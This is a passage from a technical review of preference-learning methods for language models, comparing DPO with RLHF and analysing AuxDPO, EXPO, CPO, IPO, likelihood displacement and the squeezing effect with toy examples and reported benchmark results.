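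The experiments behind the defence included more than 12,000 runs over six language models and two datasets. The researchers compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a simpler classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison without using the other response as input. The classifier generally did better in best-of-500 sampling, although the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that a reward model can do without the exact Bradley-Terry likelihood. However, the researchers simulated the annotators by scoring each response with an existing reward model and adding logistic noise. Every label was therefore based on one model's scores, so the experiments could not show what happens when real annotators want different things.

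## Replacing the optimal policy with the trained one

Even if a single score explains every choice, DPO must still replace π*, the best of all possible distributions, with π_θ, a distribution that a network can produce. This did no harm in the toy case, where all three probabilities could be adjusted freely. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and response, so raising one probability can change many others. If no setting of the parameters gives π*, minimising the DPO loss and maximising the KL-regularised objective are different problems and can have very different solutions.

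### DPO as a projection

Every policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so the policies that a network can represent correspond to a set of reward functions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the member of this set that minimises

Σ n(y₁,y₂) KL(p_true(y₁ ≻ y₂) ‖ p_θ(y₁ ≻ y₂)).

The sum runs over pairs of responses, and n is the number of times annotators compared each pair. People choose y₁ with probability p_true, while the implicit reward predicts p_θ. Gopalan and colleagues call minimizing the sum a projection of the true reward onto the set. If the set contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO can't match every pair exactly, and it fits the most frequently compared pairs best. A reward model does the same when no assignment of scores matches people's choices, but here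 the misfit arises because the network can't represent the true reward.

If its reward model is accurate, RLHF instead searches for the available policy with the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty, regardless of the comparison counts.

An example from the same paper shows how far apart the two policies can be. Three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of 1/3 and the expected reward is 1. With β = 2, the ideal policy has probabilities proportional to 1.65, 2.72 and 1. No value of θ produces this policy, because e^θ and e^(−θ) always multiply to 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second less likely.

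The implicit rewards are 2θ, −2θ and 0, leaving out a shared constant. If annotators compare only the first and third responses, DPO has to match a reward gap of 1, so it sets 2θ = 1 and θ = 0.5. The probabilities become 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307. DPO now predicts the comparisons perfectly, but the best response has lost almost half its probability and the expected reward has fallen to 0.88. Other choices of pairs lead to other policies:

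| Pairs that annotators compare | θ | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| First and third only | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.722 |
| First and second only | −0.25 | 1.09 | 1.052 |
| Second and third only | −1.00 | 1.42 | 0.888 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.21 | 1.08 | 1.048 |
| Best available policy | −0.33 | 1.13 | 1.055 |

RLHF with an accurate reward model would find the policy in the last row. (Gopalan and colleagues use an approximation for large β, which puts this optimum at θ = −0.25 with an expected reward of 1.09.) Training on comparisons of only the second and third responses yields the most reward, but it moves the policy so far from the reference that the objective ends up lower than before training.

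DPO can move in the wrong direction even when annotators compare every pair. In this example, that happens when they compare the first and third responses more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other two pairs. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help. The reference policy gives all three responses the same probability, so the failure is not caused by good responses missing from it.

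The example proves that DPO can lower the expected reward even with perfect data and perfect optimisation. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because one parameter for three responses is a much tighter restriction than a large network imposes.

### AuxDPO's extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds a free number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response. The predicted gap between two responses then includes δ(y_w) − δ(y_l). Without any restriction, these numbers could account for all the choices and leave the policy nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that, on average over prompts,

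Σ_y π_ref(y|x) δ(y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the direction in which RLHF would first push the policy if δ were the reward. Since it must be zero, δ can absorb only the part of the true reward that does not affect RLHF near the reference policy.

In the example, the gradients of log π_ref for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition becomes δ₁ = δ₂. With θ = −0.25 and δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0), the implicit rewards plus δ equal the true rewards, (1, 2, 0). Every comparison fits, so the counts no longer affect the answer. This θ is the large-β approximation to the RLHF solution, and its objective value is only 0.003 below the optimum. However, the extra variables cannot make up for missing comparisons. If annotators compare only the first and third responses, the fit requires 2θ + δ₁ − δ₃ = 1, which some δ satisfies for every θ.

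AuxDPO's implementation also differs from its theory. In the theory, possible responses vastly outnumber parameters, so many values of δ meet the condition. In the experiments, AuxDPO has one extra variable for each response in the dataset, and a large network has far more parameters than that. Usually only δ = 0 then meets the condition exactly, which reduces AuxDPO to ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each batch of data and keep δ from shrinking to zero, but their theorem does not cover this version.

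They tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses with AI-generated preference labels, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Two other variants, IPO and DPOP, scored 31.7% and 32.6%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions and tested on held-out ones, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a narrower gap. In two smaller models, AuxDPO also improved the ranking of correct answers over incorrect ones more than DPO did.

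These gains are large, but the experiments include no RLHF policy, so they cannot show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution, as it should in theory. Gopalan and colleagues report a clear advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only a small part of the network, which fits their explanation. But the jump from 27.1% to 39.3% came from training all 8 billion parameters, where the network's limits should matter least. The extra variables may also help in another way, perhaps by absorbing errors in the labels.

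### When RLHF or DPO has the advantage

RLHF also makes a realisability assumption, that its reward model can represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out whether RLHF or DPO performs better when the reward model cannot represent the true reward or the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

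| | Policy network can represent π* | Policy network cannot represent π* |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Both methods reach π* | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Reward model cannot represent the true reward** | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

When only the policy network is limited, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best available policy, as in the last row of the earlier example. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO reaches π* because it doesn't use a reward model. If both networks are limited but can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods give equally good policies.

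Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons on responses from the current policy. It can beat both methods when the two networks have the same limits. But when only the policy network is limited, it cannot always match RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss resemble the RLHF objective.

If the two networks are the same size, the policy is probably harder to learn than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time and must account for what is likely to follow. Suppose that after a certain opening, the reference policy writes a good answer with a reward of 2 half the time and a bad one with a reward of 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the opening is worth log(0.5e² + 0.5), or about 1.43, under the optimal policy. A reward model only has to distinguish the finished answers, but the policy also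 has to reflect how often the reference policy finishes well. This favours RLHF at equal size. In practice the networks may differ greatly in size, and OpenAI's InstructGPT work paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with policies of up to 175 billion.

RLHF can also outperform DPO when data is limited, even if both networks can represent their targets. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, a reward estimator that searches for a solution with few features has an error of about (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, k log d is only about 69. DPO loses this advantage because the value of the first token includes the reward the second is likely to add, and so depends on many more features. But ordinary reward-model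 training does not search for solutions with few features, so the theorem does not show that RLHF as usually practised has such a large advantage.

The team tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when they limited only the policy. Online DPO won when they limited the reward model, whether or not they also limited the policy. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models needed less data than DPO to rank responses well. These results agree with the theory, but they come from a small 2019 model with only three runs per setting.

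Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original film-review experiment to a weak reward model. A weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward.

### Implicit rewards on new text

An explicit reward model may also judge unfamiliar responses better than DPO's implicit reward does. Lin, Seto and colleagues reported this gap in 2024, especially on data unlike the training set. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause. The gap is puzzling because developers can train both kinds of reward model from the same network, using the same comparisons and loss. The explicit model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the individual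 tokens.

One possible explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it generated no correct routes.

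Their theory explains how this is possible. A policy can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin m without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than e^(m/β). With m = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need about 45 million attempts to find one.

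Razin and colleagues trace the gap instead to the wording of the training responses. If "Yes" is the preferred answer to a question, training an explicit reward model to score it higher will usually raise the score of "Sure" too, because the two have similar internal representations. A policy divides probability among the possible words at each position, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, they prove that an implicit reward model never rises above chance on words missing from the training data.

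The result was even worse when Razin and colleagues trained each of four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, and then reworded both. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed their ranking of the reworded answers.

Results on real preference data were more mixed. The team trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit models were usually more accurate on the ordinary test set and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, implicit models did as well or better. The implicit models' weakness is therefore more with new wording than with new subjects. This matters for DPO because the implicit reward depends on how likely the policy is to give an answer, relative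 to the reference model. If training lowers the implicit reward of a good paraphrase, the model also becomes less likely to give that answer.

### Explicit preference optimisation

Some researchers conclude that training should not involve an implicit reward at all. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, propose a method called EXPO that begins with a different target. They want a policy whose relative probabilities match the rates at which people choose:

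π(y₁|x) / [π(y₁|x) + π(y₂|x)] = P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the target policy π is proportional to exp(r). In the original toy case, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the target probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. One version of EXPO fits the policy's probability ratios directly to the comparisons and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Another fits the policy's predicted preferences to a weighted average of the labels and the reference policy's predictions.

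Hu and colleagues make two objections to DPO and a broad family of related losses. First, if the reference policy already matches the target on some prompts, these losses cannot preserve its behaviour there while improving it elsewhere. Second, as β approaches zero, DPO moves towards a policy that always returns the best response, with no variety.

Both objections are correct, but they apply equally to the objective that DPO inherits from RLHF. Suppose the reference policy in the toy case is already (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). With β = 1, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies these probabilities by exp(r) once more and, after normalisation, raises the probability of the best response from 0.665 to 0.867. DPO would be right to make the same change, because its objective rewards doing so. EXPO's target would still produce the brush-off 9% of the time, and whether a chatbot should match that target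 instead is a question of goals.

EXPO does not remove the realisability problem either. A network that cannot represent the new target must still fit some pairs at the expense of others, and the result again depends on how many comparisons each pair has. But EXPO is not claimed to find the RLHF solution, so a limited network does not invalidate a claimed equivalence.

In a test with three responses and target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO reached the target when the penalty was very small, while DPO and IPO put almost all the probability on the first response. Hu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with EXPO and compared it with a DPO-trained one on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to 805 questions against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates were almost identical, at 14.64% for EXPO and 14.62% for DPO. After an adjustment for answer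 length, they were 20.3% for EXPO and 16.7% for DPO.

### Must the optimal policy rank the preferred response first?

The toy case already casts doubt on the condition Yang and colleagues place on DPO, that the RLHF-optimal policy must favour the preferred response. A more extreme case shows where their argument goes wrong.

For a pair of responses, define a policy's log-ratio as log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the policy favours the preferred response. The closed form implies that

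log-ratio under π* = log-ratio under π_ref + (reward gap)/β.

Suppose the reference log-ratio is −5, the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.5. The optimal log-ratio is then −5 + 1/0.5 = −3. The worse response is about 148 times as likely as the better one under the reference policy and still about 20 times as likely under the optimal policy, so Yang and colleagues' condition fails badly.

Now suppose we train with DPO on unlimited comparisons of this pair. People choose the better response σ(1), or 73.1%, of the time. The loss is lowest when DPO predicts the same rate, which requires 0.5 × (log-ratio + 5) = 1, so the log-ratio is again −3. DPO and RLHF agree exactly, even though the condition fails. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that substituting π* into the Bradley-Terry formula is valid whatever the sign of the log-ratio. They maintain that the two objectives still differ, because DPO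 can always lower its loss by raising the log-ratio.

That is true only if every label for a pair favours the same response. Public datasets often contain just one label per pair, so this is common. DPO then treats the preferred response as certain to win, and its loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows towards infinity. But DPO with one-sided labels also overshoots when the reference log-ratio is +5 and the condition holds, in which case the true optimum is +7.

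In theory, one-sided labels also affect DPO and RLHF alike. A sufficiently flexible reward model trained on the same labels would make the reward gap infinite, and the RLHF-optimal log-ratio would become infinite too. Real training avoids these extremes because developers stop early and networks share parameters between prompts. Hu and colleagues prove that with one label per pair, the exact DPO solution does not depend on the reference policy. They attribute the reference policy's influence in practice to such limits on training.

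Yang and colleagues change their assumptions about the labels halfway through their proof. To show that the condition is sufficient, they assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. To show that it is necessary, they raise the log-ratio of one pair and point out that the loss falls, which assumes that all the labels for that pair agree. That step would also work if the condition held.

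The condition is still a reasonable goal for the resulting policy, since few developers want a chatbot that favours the worse answer by 20 to 1. They can weaken the penalty (with β = 0.1, the optimal log-ratio in the example would be +5) or start from a better reference policy. The paper also identifies a practical difficulty: DPO's updates shrink before it has corrected a badly ranked pair. In the example, the weight on a label favouring the better response is 0.5 at the start of training but only 0.076 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

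### How often trained policies rank pairs correctly

A policy's ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability. This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, because the implicit reward measures the change from the reference policy. In the example with a log-ratio of −3, the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, but the policy still gives it the lower probability.

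Yang and colleagues estimated that, for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, the optimal policy itself would order 45.5% of pairs wrongly. Even perfect optimisation of the objective would therefore give a ranking accuracy of only about 54.5%, so low accuracy alone does not prove that DPO has failed to optimise its objective.

The estimate depends on how the rewards are scaled. The reward gap divided by β averaged 0.20, while the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. At β = 0.1, the average reward gap is 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means people choose the better response 50.5% of the time. A clear preference, with a reward gap of 2, would shift the log-ratio by 20. Because the average gap is so small, the 45.5% figure mostly reflects how often the reference policy gives the preferred response a lower total probability. Length alone can cause this, because each additional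 token lowers a response's probability.

Trained models do fall short of what the objective allows, however. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. They also calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve, and the models were well below it. They put much of the blame on the DPO loss, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference policy. (In some cases training even lowers the probability of the preferred response, a problem known as likelihood displacement.)

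### Constrained preference optimisation

To make the policy favour preferred responses, Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the RLHF objective. It equals a coefficient γ times the average log-ratio over the preference pairs. Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), turns this into a modified DPO loss that subtracts a margin from the predicted reward gap:

−log σ( β[log-ratio under π_θ − log-ratio under π_ref] − margin ).

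The policy has to exceed the DPO target to make up for the margin. In the example with a reference log-ratio of −5, any margin above 1.5 would make the final log-ratio positive. The resulting policy is no longer optimal for the original objective, so CPO changes the goal instead of restoring equivalence with RLHF.

Yang and colleagues set the margin to γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)], which is larger for responses with low probability under the reference policy. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the formula were applied literally to whole responses like this one, the margin would exceed 10²⁹ at the paper's setting of γ = 0.25. Every pair would then receive the maximum weight, so a usable version has to rescale the probabilities.

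The gains with an ordinary reference policy were modest. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% with CPO, 25.1% with DPO and 25.9% with SimPO, a variant that uses no reference policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the scores were 32.6% with CPO, 28.9% with DPO and 30.0% with SimPO. CPO's 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's.

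CPO helped much more when the reference policy was bad. The researchers fine-tuned the reference model on the rejected responses from a fifth of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. CPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6%, against 17.2% for DPO. When they fine-tuned the reference model on the rejected responses from two-fifths of the data, the win rates were 24.3% and 16.0%.

It is less clear that CPO works for the reason its inventors give. If negative reference log-ratios were the only problem, replacing them with zero in the DPO loss should fix it. Yang and colleagues tried this and got a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same newer judge. Most of that ten-point difference must come from something else in CPO's margin, such as the greater weight it puts on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

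## Why the probability of preferred responses can fall

DPO training often lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses in a dataset, even as the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, other responses must become more likely, and the harm depends on which ones.

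### A loss that depends only on a gap

The DPO loss depends on a pair of responses only through the difference between their log-ratios, log(π_θ/π_ref). Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Take the original toy case, with a brush-off (A), half an explanation (B) and a good explanation (C), and suppose annotators compare only C with A and prefer C. With β = 1, the two trained policies below have the same loss:

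| Policy | A (rejected) | B (never compared) | C (preferred) | Implicit reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Trained, C rises | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.303 | 0.095 |
| Trained, C falls | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 2.303 | 0.095 |

Comparisons with B would rule out the last policy. But a preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt, so it lacks comparisons for nearly every response the model could write.

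The table shows that the loss permits a fall, but it doesn't explain why training would cause one. Each DPO step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with the same weight, βw, which shrinks as the gap grows. Suppose every response had its own adjustable score, and the policy turned scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A small step would then add to the preferred score, subtract the same amount from the rejected score and leave the other scores unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely.

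In a real network, responses share parameters. For a one-word response, the network computes an internal vector h from the prompt and scores each word by the inner product of h with that word's own vector. A DPO step moves h along the difference between the preferred word's vector and the rejected word's, which raises the score of every word whose vector has a positive inner product with that difference. Suppose the word vectors have a single coordinate for agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the positive direction, because −1 − (−2) = 1. A move of one unit changes the three scores by +1, −1 and −2. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" were 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, they become 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. The DPO loss falls because "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but both words have lost probability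 to "Yes".

Training also changes the word vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred word's probability rises less, or falls more, the more its vector aligns with the rejected word's. The same happens if the vectors of other likely words point along the difference between those two vectors.

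*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation. It differentiates the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves and finds that the gradient for the rejected response is π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x) times as large as the one for the preferred response. As the rejected response becomes rare, its gradient grows without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. But training adjusts the parameters, and a change in the parameters moves a small probability by a correspondingly small amount. This cancels the ratio, so the two responses have equal weights in the parameter gradient.

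The experiment by Yan and colleagues is more convincing than this part of their theory. They trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The preferred responses became more likely early in training and less likely later, while probability moved to two responses that never appeared in the data. Yan and colleagues also point out that preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt usually share many words, so making the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely.

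### One-word answers and refusals

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited network capacity, long responses, the number of training examples or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these is necessary for displacement. They trained models on a single prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and used one-word responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred response's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

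| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

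The team calls displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The catastrophic cases came mainly from preference pairs whose two responses had similar meanings. Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench prompt collection. They generated two responses per prompt from each model and used a judge model to label refusals as better than compliant responses. Both models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. In those cases, the researchers used a general reward model to pick the preferred response. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%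 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, the researchers derived a similarity score from their theory. A network computes a hidden vector before each token of a response. Write H_w for the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and H_l for the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

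CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A high score means that training the model to make the rejected response less likely also strongly lowers the probability of the preferred one. The exact theory gives each pair of hidden vectors its own coefficient. Most of these coefficients turned out to be positive, so the score sets them all to one.

The team took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of the score and trained three models on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, without exception. On low-scoring pairs, the preferred responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

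### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland described a related mechanism in 2024, which they called the squeezing effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO lowers the probability of every response except the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

A preferred response can lose probability when training pushes down a rejected one. A step that lowers one word's log-probability lowers that word's score and raises each other word's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third words have become less likely even though training did not push them down directly. The rejected word had a probability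 of only 0.01 to begin with, so most of the first word's gain came from the other two.

If the preferred and rejected words compete at the same position, the push towards the preferred word cancels this side effect. In longer responses, the two pushes mostly act after different preceding text, so they don't cancel. The example suggests the effect is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for models that take images as well as text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks low, whose gradients can remain large and noisy even when the loss is small.

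Squeezing is different from displacement, although some papers treat them as the same thing. Squeezing concerns where probability goes, and it would help a preferred response that was already the most likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where pushing down rejected responses makes errors grow fastest. To reduce squeezing, it uses an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses during training, and uses this analysis to identify harmful tokens before each update.

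### When the labels look certain

With one label per pair, the downward push on the rejected response never stops, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, as the discussion of one-sided labels showed. This makes the push more damaging than one that stopped at the right point. Raising the preferred response's probability can widen the gap only so far, since that probability cannot exceed 1. In the toy case, C's log-ratio can rise to at most log(1/0.2), or 1.609. Any further widening must come from pushing A's probability towards zero, which can also lower C's probability because the two responses share parameters.

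*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. The closed-form optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the strength β of the KL penalty. Real preferences are seldom unanimous, but small samples often are. If people choose the better response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time.

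Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

Their solution starts from a more general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Choosing Ψ(q) = log[q/(1−q)] gives the objective of RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function rewards near-certainty heavily, so raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts for as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

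Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward of a response is then its average chance of winning, which lies between 0 and 1. Even with unanimous labels, the optimal policy cannot change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of more than e^(1/β). To train on recorded choices, IPO minimises

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2β))²],

where h is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, and the loss rises again if training overshoots it. If only 80% of the labels for a pair agree, the best value of h is 3. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that in a synthetic test with a few fixed options, DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

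IPO limits the gap but still does not constrain the level of either probability, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes. The two trained policies in the toy table have the same IPO loss too. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO in their one-word tests.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of the fixed target. IPO trains every compared pair towards the same gap, so if annotators prefer y₃ to y₂ and y₂ to y₁, it places y₃ two gaps above y₁. If they also compare y₃ with y₁ directly and prefer y₃, IPO trains that pair towards one gap too. The distance then shrinks to 4/3 of a gap, even though the new label is more evidence that y₃ is better.

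### Degenerate minimisers

Fisch and colleagues also show that a policy minimises the DPO loss if it never returns a rejected response and gives each preferred response some probability, however small. This result assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. In the toy case, a policy that never returned A, returned B 99.9% of the time and returned C 0.1% of the time would have a loss of zero. Increasing β would only slow the approach to such a policy.

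The policy that always returns C also has a loss of zero, so the result does not imply that training will reach a bad minimum. To show that training can reach one, Fisch and colleagues study a simple model that ignores word order and gives each word one adjustable score. Suppose the preferred answer is "the sky scatters blue" and the rejected one is "the sky reflects blue". DPO raises the score of "scatters", lowers that of "reflects", and leaves the other scores unchanged. Eventually the model almost always writes "scatters scatters scatters scatters". With a ten-word vocabulary and equal starting scores, the preferred answer first becomes about 1.8 times as likely and then its probability falls towards zero, much as it did for preferred responses in the network that Yan and colleagues trained. The example shows why near-identical pairs are risky, although a language model that takes context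 into account would not fail so crudely.

### Longer training and image models

Once the probability of a preferred response starts to fall, it may keep falling. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs (passes through the data) on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. The quality of the model's own summaries also declined. GPT-4 preferred them over the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Overfitting may have caused both declines, and developers commonly run DPO for only one epoch.

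When training lowers the probability of good image descriptions, a model may come to rely on what usually appears in text. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first, began to decline after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, DPO lowered the larger model's score from 88.48 to 86.89.

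Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, but the reward for preferred responses ended above zero, the reference level. By Razin and colleagues' definition, DPO had only lost part of an earlier gain, which is a milder problem. Huang and colleagues' method, ACPO, weakens the push against the rejected response once the reward gap reaches a target that grows with the length of the two responses. It kept the preferred reward near +10 and raised the POPE score to 89.22. IPO scored 88.71 although its rewards hardly moved, so a high preferred reward is not the only way to avoid the drop in POPE score.

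### When a fall is harmless or expected

Sometimes the optimal policy makes a preferred response less likely. In the toy case, people prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, but with β = 0.5, the optimal policy lowers the probability of B from 0.300 to 0.163 because C is even better. A dataset that paired only B with A would show displacement even if training had found the optimal policy.

An average fall is unavoidable if the preferred responses are typical of what the reference policy writes. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's own responses is

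E[log(π_θ/π_ref)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

which is never positive. At the toy optimum with β = 1, it is −0.327. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites earlier work that used this argument to conclude that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. That conclusion is too strong. Preferred responses are the winners of comparisons, so they need not be typical, and they became more likely on the low-CHES pairs. The argument applies best when developers have just fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for public datasets.

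Many falls in a preferred response's probability are harmless because the probability moves to other wordings of the same answer. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction following as a sign that such falls are often harmless there. A fall is more dangerous in refusal training, where the probability may move from a refusal to a harmful answer. Developers cannot distinguish these cases from a log-probability curve, so they have to sample responses from the trained model and read or score them.

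### Terms that protect the preferred response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. With r for the implicit reward, its loss is

−log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − λ max(0, −r(y_w)) ).

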